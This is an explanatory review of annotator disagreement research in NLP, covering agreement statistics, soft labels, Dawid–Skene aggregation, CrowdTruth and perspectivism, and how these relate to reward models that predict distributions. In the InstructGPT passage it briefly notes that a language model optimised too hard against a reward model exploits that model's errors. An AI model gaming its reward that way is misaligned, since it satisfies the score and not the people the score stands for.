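# Annotator disagreement research and the origins of reward models that predict distributions

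## Labels, annotators and reward models: the basic ideas

Annotators are people who label, score or compare texts so that researchers can train a model on the results. Annotator disagreement occurs when two of them give the same text different labels. For a long time, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, usually removed these differences before training. Since about 2015, a growing number of them have argued that the differences carry information, and some train models to predict how a group of annotators will split.

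A reward model learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers, and chatbot developers use those scores to train the language model. Reward models usually give each answer one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores, and several later designs do something similar.

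Reward models that predict distributions resemble models from annotator disagreement research, but the resemblance alone does not establish that reward modelling took the idea from there. Both groups fit probabilities to human choices with formulas older than either line of work, so they could have reached similar designs separately. Reward-model researchers could also have borrowed from AI safety research on systems that must serve several people with different aims, or from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Knowing what each kind of model predicts, and from what data, helps in judging where the idea came from.

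### How a labelled dataset comes about

The simplest way to label a dataset is to have one expert do all of it. That works for small collections, but the expert's biases affect every label. Most large projects therefore use several experts, who typically produce two or three annotations per item. A further step, called adjudication, resolves their differences and leaves one "gold" label. Because experts are expensive, many projects now use crowdsourcing, in which many people, usually not experts, label items for small payments or as part of a game. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) describe these practices in *Learning from Disagreement* and point out that most projects, whichever practice they choose, assume that each item has one true or preferred reading.

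Some items have more than one reasonable label. Uma and colleagues give a transcript in which one speaker asks another to hook engine E2 to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could reasonably refer to the engine or the boxcar, and the boxcar becomes the likelier answer only much later, when the speakers talk of filling "it" with oranges. The ambiguity may not matter for the conversation, but an annotator still has to record what "it" refers to.

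Other differences are mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use the kind of task to separate mistakes from meaningful disagreement. If annotators count how often the name Susan occurs in a document, there is one right number, and any other answer is noise. If they mark which sentences are sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement as signal. They add that even subjective tasks contain some noise, from tired annotators or unclear instructions. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses slightly different categories, tracing disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators.

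### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check a dataset by measuring how far its annotators agree. A raw percentage misleads, since two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Anna and Ben each read the same 100 comments and mark the offensive ones. Both mark 40 of the comments, and both leave 30 unmarked. Anna alone marks another 10, and Ben alone marks another 20. They agree on 70 comments, so observed agreement is 0.70. Anna marks 50 per cent of the comments and Ben marks 60 per cent. If they marked comments independently at random at those rates, they would both mark a comment with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa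 is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The correction can be large when one label is rare. Suppose Anna and Ben label 100 comments. They both mark 2 as offensive, both pass 88, and each marks 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90 per cent of the comments, but chance agreement is about 87 per cent, so kappa is only 0.23. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, any fixed threshold for "good" agreement is hard to defend.

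For larger groups of annotators, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa if every annotator sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha otherwise. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that alpha-like coefficients may suit many language datasets better than kappa because they can weight some disagreements more heavily than others, although their values are even harder to interpret.

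None of these coefficients distinguishes a careless annotator from one with a different but defensible view. High agreement does not guarantee quality either. Kraus and Kroll retell how a research team sorted television programmes by level of violence and worked hard to make its annotators agree. The annotators did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

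### Majority labels and soft labels

Suppose ten annotators read a comment, and six call it offensive while four do not. A researcher who wants a single label uses the majority label, which is the most frequent answer (here "offensive"), and drops the other four votes. A soft label keeps the share of votes for each answer, here 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive".

The choice matters because of the way classifiers learn. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts the model to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If p is the target share of each label and q the probability that the model gives it, then

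H(p, q) = −Σ p log q

with the sum running over the labels. For a majority label the target is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for the alternative, so the loss reduces to −log q, where q is the predicted probability of "offensive". For the soft label it is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the two losses compare as follows.

| Predicted probability of "offensive" | Loss against the soft label | Loss against the majority label |
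|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

The loss against the soft label is lowest at 0.6, the annotators' share, and nearly twice as high for a confident prediction of 0.95. The loss against the majority label keeps falling as the prediction moves towards 1, so training pushes the model towards a certainty that the ten annotators did not have.

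It is possible to see why the minimum lies where it does by splitting the cross-entropy in two, as Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, do:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' answers, which measures how evenly they split. It does not depend on the model, so no prediction can push the loss below it. In the example it is 0.67. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the annotators' shares, and it is zero only when the two match. At a prediction of 0.95, it makes up the remaining 0.56 of the loss. Researchers can also use other measures of distance. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), which tests soft labels for detecting hate speech, lists the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and mean squared error. Researchers also use cross-entropy to grade finished models, and it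 was the main metric in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement.

Singh and colleagues trained otherwise identical classifiers on the two kinds of label, using three datasets: sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, with 100 annotations per item; text labelled for politeness, with about 7; and hard-to-classify images, with 50. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent and did not significantly change it on the other two. They also moderately improved the match with annotators. According to the paper's results table, divergence from the annotators' shares fell by 13, 16 and 32 per cent. (The abstract gives an average of 32 per cent, which matches only the image result; the mean of the three is about 20.)

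The soft-label loss doesn't require computing the shares in advance, which matters for the comparison with reward models. If a researcher enters the ten votes as ten separate training examples, each with its own hard label, the average loss over the ten is exactly the soft-label loss, and the best prediction is again 0.6. A dataset that keeps individual votes therefore still contains the information that taking the majority would discard.

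### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Lambert (2025) breaks the method into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

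Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed this recipe at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the initial training. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. This produced comparisons quickly, since a ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model took in a prompt and an answer and returned one number. Finally, the team trained the language model to raise that number, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a language model optimised too hard against a reward model will exploit its errors.

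People supply comparisons and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B when their scores are r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Only the difference counts: as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. For each comparison in the data the training loss is

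loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

which falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one.

This is cross-entropy again, with "which answer won" as the label. If ten annotators compare A with B and six choose A, and all ten comparisons go into the training data, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. To do so, it must score A log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B. An ordinary reward model can therefore reproduce a 6–4 split between two answers, as a soft-label classifier does. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the standard loss in this form, with the share of choices for each answer as the target.

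Because Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single score, the splits it predicts for different pairs are linked. If 60 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the score differences add up, and the model predicts that 69 per cent prefer A to C, whatever annotators actually choose. The scores also don't show why annotators split. Two nearly identical answers will divide them evenly, but so may a bland answer and one that half the annotators love and half detest. Bradley–Terry assigns a score difference of zero in both cases. A distributional reward model could give the divisive answer a wide range of scores and the bland one a narrow range.

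### What a predicted distribution can stand for

A model that outputs "0.6 offensive", or a wide range of scores for an answer, may be expressing any of several things.

A distribution of labels may describe differences of opinion among people. For example, six of ten annotators might consider a comment offensive every time they saw it, while the other four never would. Researchers who hold that datasets and models should preserve such differences call their position perspectivism.

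The same 0.6 may describe inconsistency within one person. Suppose ten annotators have identical views, and each finds the comment borderline and would call it offensive six times out of ten. On average, they too produce six votes against four. A researcher with one vote per person cannot distinguish this case from a real division of opinion without asking the same people the same question again. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this reading naturally. Lambert describes observed preferences under the formula as a noisy reflection of each item's strength and does not mention different groups of judges.

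A model may also be unsure because it has seen too little data. A classifier trained on few comments of a given kind may predict 0.6 where annotators would be unanimous. More training examples reduce this uncertainty, but they don't remove disagreement among people. The number of annotators also matters, because ten votes are a small sample. A 6–4 split would be unsurprising if the share of the wider population who would choose the label with six votes were anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

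Models that confuse a shortage of data with disagreement among users can do harm, because the remedies differ. A developer can collect more data to fix a shortage, but when users disagree, the developer has to decide whom the system should serve. Even NLP researchers were late to separate the two. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly trained on soft labels or evaluated against them, and seldom compared a model's own uncertainty with the distribution of its annotators' answers. It combines soft-label training with a method for estimating the model's uncertainty separately.

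Siththaranjan and colleagues draw these distinctions differently. Their distributions represent the effect of "hidden context", which is anything that influences a judgment but is not given to the reward model as input. They explicitly exclude uncertainty from limited data, and note that their distributions need not narrow to a single value even with infinite data. But hidden context includes both the annotator's identity and a single annotator's random errors, so a wide distribution from one of their models is not by itself evidence that two people disagree.

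## From labelling error to soft labels in NLP, up to 2021

### One true label and many fallible annotators

The best-known statistical method for combining conflicting labels began in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates when several doctors record different histories for the same patient and nobody can check which is right. NLP researchers later used their model to combine several annotators' labels into one.

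The model assumes that every item has one true category, which nobody observes. It needs to know how common each category is, called its prevalence. It also needs an error table for each annotator, giving the probability of each label she might choose when the item belongs to a given category. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an item belongs to category k:

P(category k | labels) ∝ prevalence of k × Π P(annotator's label | category k)

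with the product running over the annotators who labelled the item.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter worked through a small example in which category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 a prevalence of 0.8. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2.

| Annotator | Label chosen | Probability of that label if the item is in category 1 | Probability of that label if the item is in category 2 |
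|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For category 1 the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for category 2 it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Category 1 won the vote, but its probability is 0.11. Even if both categories were equally common, it would be about 0.34, because A and B often mistake category 2 for category 1, while C rarely mistakes category 1 for category 2.

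In practice a researcher knows neither the error tables nor the true categories, but could easily work out either from the other. Dawid and Skene therefore estimate each in turn. The procedure can start with each item's vote shares as a first guess at its category. It then fills in the error tables by counting labels, weighted by these probabilities. If an item has a 0.7 probability of being offensive, each label on it counts as 0.7 of a label on an offensive item and 0.3 of a label on an inoffensive one. The new tables give new probabilities for the items, which give new tables, and this repeats until the numbers settle. This is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm in the paper's title, which Dawid and Skene describe as slow but sure.

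The error tables deal well with some kinds of bad annotator. Someone who picks category 1 for 90 per cent of items whatever they contain has no effect on the result. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, since the model can reverse the answers. (If too many annotators are always wrong, Passonneau and Carpenter note, the model can't tell which answers to reverse.)

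Crowdsourcing made this kind of correction attractive, because it replaced a few experts with many people of unknown reliability. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label data for five language tasks. They collected ten labels per item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82. In one task, people rated the emotions in news headlines, and the average of four non-experts' ratings agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert's did. In another, people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority label of ten non-experts matched the expert label 89.7 per cent of the time.

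Snow and colleagues also used Dawid and Skene's error tables, but filled them in by comparing annotators with a sample of expert labels instead of running EM. The correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 per cent on the sentence pairs and 3.4 per cent on a task about the order of events. They used expert labels as their standard throughout, but the crowd caught one expert mistake. The expert data had marked "president" as the head of a company in a sentence about the Egyptian president, and nine of ten annotators rejected that meaning.

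None of this allows for an item with two defensible labels. Suppose ten annotators, each right 80 per cent of the time on other items, split 6–4 in favour of calling a comment offensive. If the two labels are equally common, the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.94. If 100 such annotators split 60–40, the odds exceed a trillion to one. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases. More votes reduce the model's uncertainty about which label is true, but they only make the soft label a more precise estimate of how annotators answer.

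The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true category is fixed, which fails when a group shares a different reading of the comment. According to *Beyond Consensus*, later models in this family added features such as item difficulty but still looked for a single hidden label. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that this way of thinking confuses two senses of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but she may belong to the community that a comment attacks and understand it better than the others do. In that case, the average may be the prejudiced answer.

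### Early exceptions

A few researchers had treated disagreement differently well before 2015. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) asked a fairly large group of untrained annotators what pronouns and similar expressions referred to, and let them mark an expression as ambiguous. They also looked for expressions that no one had marked as ambiguous but that different annotators had interpreted differently. A project with one annotator per item would miss this kind of ambiguity, even if the annotator were an expert.

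Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, used annotator disagreement to train part-of-speech taggers. These label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the line between some of these classes is debatable. Plank and colleagues used a small sample of tweets that two people had tagged to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of tags. They then trained taggers with a smaller penalty for the confusions that people also make, though each word still had one correct tag. The taggers did better on data from other annotation projects and, more surprisingly, on data that followed the same guidelines.

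### CrowdTruth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the idea that each example has a single correct label. Most of their evidence came from a medical task in which annotators choose the relation a sentence expresses between two highlighted terms, such as a drug and a disease. They proposed CrowdTruth, a method that uses the spread of annotators' answers as data. They also listed seven common beliefs about annotation that they considered myths.

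| Belief | Aroyo and Welty's objection |
|---|---|
| Each item has one correct interpretation | A sentence linking gadolinium agents to a disease can reasonably express either "cause" or "side effect" |
| Disagreement is bad | It can reveal a vague sentence, an ambiguous relation or a careless annotator |
| Detailed guidelines help | They raise agreement by making annotators choose answers they may not believe |
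| One annotator is enough | Some sentences have five or six popular readings |
| Experts are better | Medical experts marked relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not state them |
| All examples are equal | A vague sentence should count for less than a clear one in training and testing |
| Labels stay valid | Whether Osama bin Laden counts as a terrorist in a text depends partly on when someone labels it |

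The evidence that the crowd was more accurate than the experts is weaker than it looks, because it depends on one relation. Averaged over 12 relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79, but on "associated with" the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without that relation, the experts average 0.84 and the crowd 0.80. The evidence that experts disagreed among themselves is stronger, since they reached agreement on only 30 per cent of the sentences.

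Aroyo and Welty explained annotator disagreement with a triangle adapted from Ogden and Richards's 1923 theory of meaning. The triangle's corners are the sentence, the annotator who interprets it, and the relation it might express. Disagreement can come from any corner, through a vague sentence, a careless annotator or a badly chosen set of relations.

CrowdTruth tries to separate these causes with vectors. An annotator's answer becomes a list of ones and zeros, with a place for each relation and two more for "none" and "other". Adding up the lists gives a vector of counts for the sentence. The score of a relation is the cosine of the angle between this vector and one that contains only that relation, which works out as

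score = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every option)

A sentence's clarity is its highest score. In one of the published examples all 13 annotators chose "symptom", so the clarity is 1. In another, "other" received 4 votes, "none" 3, "causes" 2, "symptom" 2 and "associated with" 1. The sum of squares is 34, and the clarity is 4/√34, or 0.69. (Aroyo and Welty print 0.61, which doesn't follow from the counts in their figure.)

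"Other" got a third of the votes in that sentence but a cosine score of 0.69, so the score is not a share of the votes. Aroyo and Welty nevertheless treat it as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, and *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) still uses the cosine as its core measure. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) uses the share of annotators who chose an answer, weighted by each annotator's estimated quality. This share is exactly a soft label if all annotators have the same quality and choose one answer each.

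Dumitrache and colleagues calculate the quality of sentences, annotators and labels together. Every score starts at 1. A sentence scores well if its annotators agree, and annotators with higher scores count for more. An annotator scores well by agreeing with the others, and clearer sentences count for more, so disagreeing over a vague sentence lowers their score less than disagreeing over a clear one. The calculation repeats until the scores settle. The method closely resembles Dawid and Skene's alternation but has no true label.

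CrowdTruth 2.0 still rates annotators by how much they agree with others, which puts minorities at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 people label a set of comments, and the same four always choose "offensive" while the other sixteen always choose "not offensive". After one round of the formulas, each of the four has a quality of about 0.03 and each of the sixteen about 0.76. Weighting by quality reduces the share for "offensive" from 20 per cent to under 1 per cent. Aroyo and Welty had described a gentler rule, under which an annotator was low-quality only if she consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with anyone else.

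Aroyo and Welty report that CrowdTruth's annotator scores were more than 90 per cent effective at identifying low-quality workers. They cite a 2013 study, for which *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) gives an accuracy of 0.88. CrowdTruth seems better suited to preserving ambiguity in a text than to preserving the views of a small group.

### Experiments with many labels per item

Much of the evidence against the idea that disagreement would shrink towards a single true label with more annotators or more context came from textual inference. This is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers had expected high agreement because the task looks like a matter of logic. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) compared crowd answers with the official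 labels in a large inference dataset and found many sentence pairs for which the estimated probability of the official label was below 80 per cent.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the reply. They took about 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and collected 50 judgments of each. Annotators used a sliding scale to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If everyone were aiming at the same answer and missing it slightly, the judgments should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore checked whether a single bell curve or a mixture of several was better at predicting judgments they had held back. For about 20 per cent of the pairs, the mixture was better. Disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context annotators saw. The probabilities from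 a leading inference model did not resemble the spread of human judgments, so researchers could not infer disagreement from an ordinary classifier's confidence.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did something similar for images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and deer. Peterson and colleagues collected about 511,000 judgments of its 10,000 test images, roughly 50 per image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. People agreed on most images, but one with the official label "deer" drew 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse. Classifiers trained on the vote shares generalised better to images from other collections than classifiers trained on single labels, and they were harder to fool with images altered to cause mistakes.

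*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. The items are 3,113 sentence pairs from two inference datasets and 1,532 short stories, each with two explanations from which annotators chose the better fit. The tested models were almost perfect on items where people agreed strongly but barely better than guessing where people agreed little, and none predicted the distribution of human labels well. Nie and colleagues chose the sentence pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so ChaosNLI shows how models handle contested items but provides little evidence of how common such items are.

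These experiments made it hard to dismiss all disagreement as carelessness. They are less useful for showing who disagrees, since a second peak in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data could again come from individual annotators wavering instead of stable differences between annotators. *Beyond Consensus* cites some evidence of wavering from a 2025 study, in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four tasks.

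### Training on soft labels

Researchers could then use the vote shares as training targets with the cross-entropy loss described earlier. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2022) traces this approach from Peterson and colleagues' work on images to NLP, where researchers also tried Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the loss.

*Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) combined soft labels with ordinary ones. Its networks had two outputs on top of shared layers. The main output predicted the single official label. The other predicted the distribution of annotators' labels, and its error was added to the training loss, so the shared layers had to learn something about disagreement. These networks consistently outperformed similar ones with only the main output. Earlier attempts to use disagreement by dropping or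 down-weighting contested items had given inconsistent results.

Fornaciari and colleagues also tried the loss in both directions, because KL divergence is not symmetric. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split and a 95–5 prediction, swapping the two distributions lowers the divergence from 0.56 to 0.33. The ordinary direction heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer people chose, while the reversed direction penalises it more for giving probability to answers people did not choose.

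The gain in this study was in predicting the official label. *Beyond Consensus* describes the study's soft labels as regularisation, meaning they kept the model from becoming overconfident on ambiguous items. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), a competition entry, objects that such methods use disagreement to improve optimisation without preserving the perspectives behind the disagreement. By 2021, then, the goal of training on annotator distributions was not necessarily a model that outputs them.

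### Measuring a predicted distribution

If the annotators' distribution is what a model should predict, accuracy is a poor test. A model that always predicts the majority label with complete confidence has perfect accuracy, however badly it misjudges the minority. Researchers therefore use "soft" measures, which score the whole predicted distribution. Besides cross-entropy and KL divergence, a common one is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m:

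JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

With natural logarithms it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The measures can give quite different impressions of the same predictions.

| Annotators' split | Model's prediction | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60–40 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–40 | 50–50 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 60–40 | 95–5 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
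| 100–0 | 95–5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100–0 | 1–99 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.67 |

Cross-entropy gives a perfect prediction on a contested item a much worse score (0.67) than a slightly wrong prediction on a unanimous item (0.05). This does not affect the ranking of two models on the same data, because the minimum possible score is the same for both, but raw cross-entropy scores are not comparable across datasets with different amounts of disagreement. KL divergence subtracts this minimum. Cross-entropy and KL divergence both have no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it is bounded, but it penalises bad mistakes less heavily.

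Soft measures can also obscure a wrong majority label. If annotators split 52–48 and the model predicts 48–52, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is less than 0.001, even though the model has picked the minority label. A system that has to make one decision per item, such as whether to remove a comment, may need an accuracy score as well.

### When soft labels help

In their 2021 survey, Uma and colleagues compared four main families of methods, training models with each method on the same datasets. The first family reduces the annotations to one label, by majority vote or with a model such as Dawid and Skene's. The second removes items with too much disagreement, and the third trains directly on soft labels. The fourth uses soft and official labels together, as Fornaciari and colleagues did, or changes the penalties, as Plank, Hovy and Søgaard had done.

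The best method depended heavily on how the models were scored, and also on the data. With large datasets and many judgments per item from good annotators, training on soft labels beat training on aggregated labels and even on expert gold labels. This held for soft measures and, perhaps less predictably, for accuracy. On datasets without those advantages, using gold and soft labels together generally gave the best accuracy.

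Sampling error probably explains part of this. If 60 per cent of a population would call a comment offensive, three annotators drawn from it will be unanimous 28 per cent of the time, and in those cases the soft label will show no disagreement. The standard error of the measured share is about 28 percentage points with three annotators, 15 with ten, 7 with fifty and 5 with a hundred. Aroyo and Welty had found in their medical task that the pattern of answers settled only at about 15 annotators per sentence, while many NLP datasets have three to five per item.

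Soft labels can still help a little when annotators are few. *Crowd-Calibrator* compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using three to five annotations per item. Soft labels slightly improved both the soft scores and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The model trained on majority labels was highly confident almost everywhere, whether or not annotators had agreed and whether or not it was right. Soft labels spread the confidence out more, but on unanimous items as well as contested ones. This suggests the model had become less confident in general without learning precisely where people disagree.

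The survey's six datasets cover part-of-speech tagging, reference (what "it" refers to), medical relations, textual inference and two sets of images. Uma and colleagues deliberately excluded subjective tasks. Kraus and Kroll object to this exclusion and would keep disagreement on such tasks as signal. Preferences between chatbot answers are much closer to the excluded tasks than to part-of-speech tagging, so the survey's conclusions may not carry over to reward models.

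### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The first Learning with Disagreements competition, in 2021, gave researchers a common test for methods that had developed separately in NLP and computer vision. It used text and image datasets, including CIFAR-10H, and scored systems on both hard and soft measures.

The second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, moved to subjective material: hate speech, misogyny, abuse of chatbots and offensive language. Every item had a binary label. The organisers sorted items into bands by how far annotators agreed, and checked whether the predictions fell in the same band. Among the items with the most agreement, predictions fell in the right band for 84 per cent of those labelled "0" and 45 per cent of those labelled "1". Predictions for contested items often fell in a neighbouring band, and predictions overall leaned towards "0". Systems were better at predicting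 whether annotators would disagree than how much they would disagree.

One of the 2023 datasets later gained labels for the probable reason behind each disagreement, which a single soft label cannot show. *Beyond Consensus* reports that the study that supplied the categories for these labels distinguished four causes: careless annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. It found that subjectivity was the most common cause of disagreement in offensive language.

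In 2025 the third competition used four datasets, on paraphrases, irony, sarcasm and textual inference. In some of them, annotators gave ratings on a scale instead of choosing categories. Cross-entropy treats the points of a scale as unrelated, so a prediction of 1 is no worse than a prediction of 4 when everyone answered 5. For the scale ratings the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also added a second track, in which systems predicted each annotator's answers. Sorensen and Choi won both tracks overall with a language model trained to learn from examples of annotators' earlier labels in its input.

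Predicting a distribution has become a normal goal in this field, and *Beyond Consensus* describes newer methods as moving towards it. Evaluation has been slower to change. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Barbara Plank that most papers in this area still tested their models against aggregated labels. They say this is because most systems eventually produce one answer, and the only accepted way to measure its quality is by how closely it matches the aggregated label.

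## Perspectivism and models of individual annotators, 2021 to 2026

A soft label records how many annotators chose each answer but not who they were. Suppose ten people read a joke about Muslims and four call it offensive. The soft label is 0.4 whether those four are the only Muslims in the group or have nothing obvious in common, although a moderator might treat the two cases differently. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) criticise models that predict a distribution of labels for this reason, arguing that designers of moderation systems usually need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do. From about 2021, NLP researchers increasingly modelled the annotators as well as the texts.

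### Differences between groups of annotators

Some of the evidence came from comparing ordinary annotators with people who knew the subject first-hand. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites two examples. Waseem (2016) found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Patton and colleagues (2019) found that annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students.

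*Beyond Consensus* cites *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) among the evidence that toxicity judgments, including those of African American English, vary with annotators' political and racial attitudes. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a 2019 study by Sap and others in which annotators were less likely to call a text in African American English offensive if the researchers told them that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black.

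Majority labels represent some groups better than others. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite a 2021 finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues that aggregated labels match the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are under-represented in most annotator pools.

To study such differences, researchers need individual labels and information about the people who gave them, but few datasets provide both. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built DICES, a dataset for evaluating the safety of conversational AI, with labels from many annotators. It extended this research from social media posts to chatbot conversations, which are closer to what reward models judge.

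### The perspectivist position

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) attributes disagreement to the annotator, the text and the context, which includes the annotator's state of mind at the time. It also describes a polarisation index, which compares agreement within groups of annotators with agreement between the groups. In the example of the joke, polarisation is high if the four Muslims all choose "offensive" and the other six all choose "not offensive", and low if each group splits.

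Basile, Fell and colleagues mainly criticise how researchers test models. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) had suggested testing only on items that annotators agree about, and Bowman and Dahl (2021) had proposed removing biases and artefacts from the data. Basile, Fell and colleagues object that leaving out contested items may raise scores but hides part of the task. They prefer to compare predictions with the full distribution of labels. For highly subjective tasks, they also discuss a more radical proposal from 2020 to train a separate model on each annotator's labels, test it against the same annotator's judgments and average the results.

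Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, called the general approach "data perspectivism" and distinguished a weak version from a strong one. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect several opinions on each item but may then reduce them to one label, for example by having experts discuss the item and agree on an answer. Under strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the labels when they train or test a model. Later work usually cites a 2023 paper with the same title by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile.

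According to Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, the simplest perspectivist method is to repeat an item in the training data once for each label it received, which amounts to training on soft labels. A reward model trained on every annotator's comparisons would also meet the definition of perspectivism, even if its developers did not know the term.

Later definitions of weak perspectivism differ. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* limits it to collecting and analysing individual labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines it as the belief that there is a correct answer which some annotators approximate better than others, and lists Dawid and Skene's method, which was built to remove disagreement, as a typical example.

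Basile, Cabitza and colleagues extend their argument beyond matters of taste. They cite low agreement in medicine, with a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia. They suggest placing tasks on a scale by how much people's judgments agree, and they accept that keeping several labels could make some datasets less reliable.

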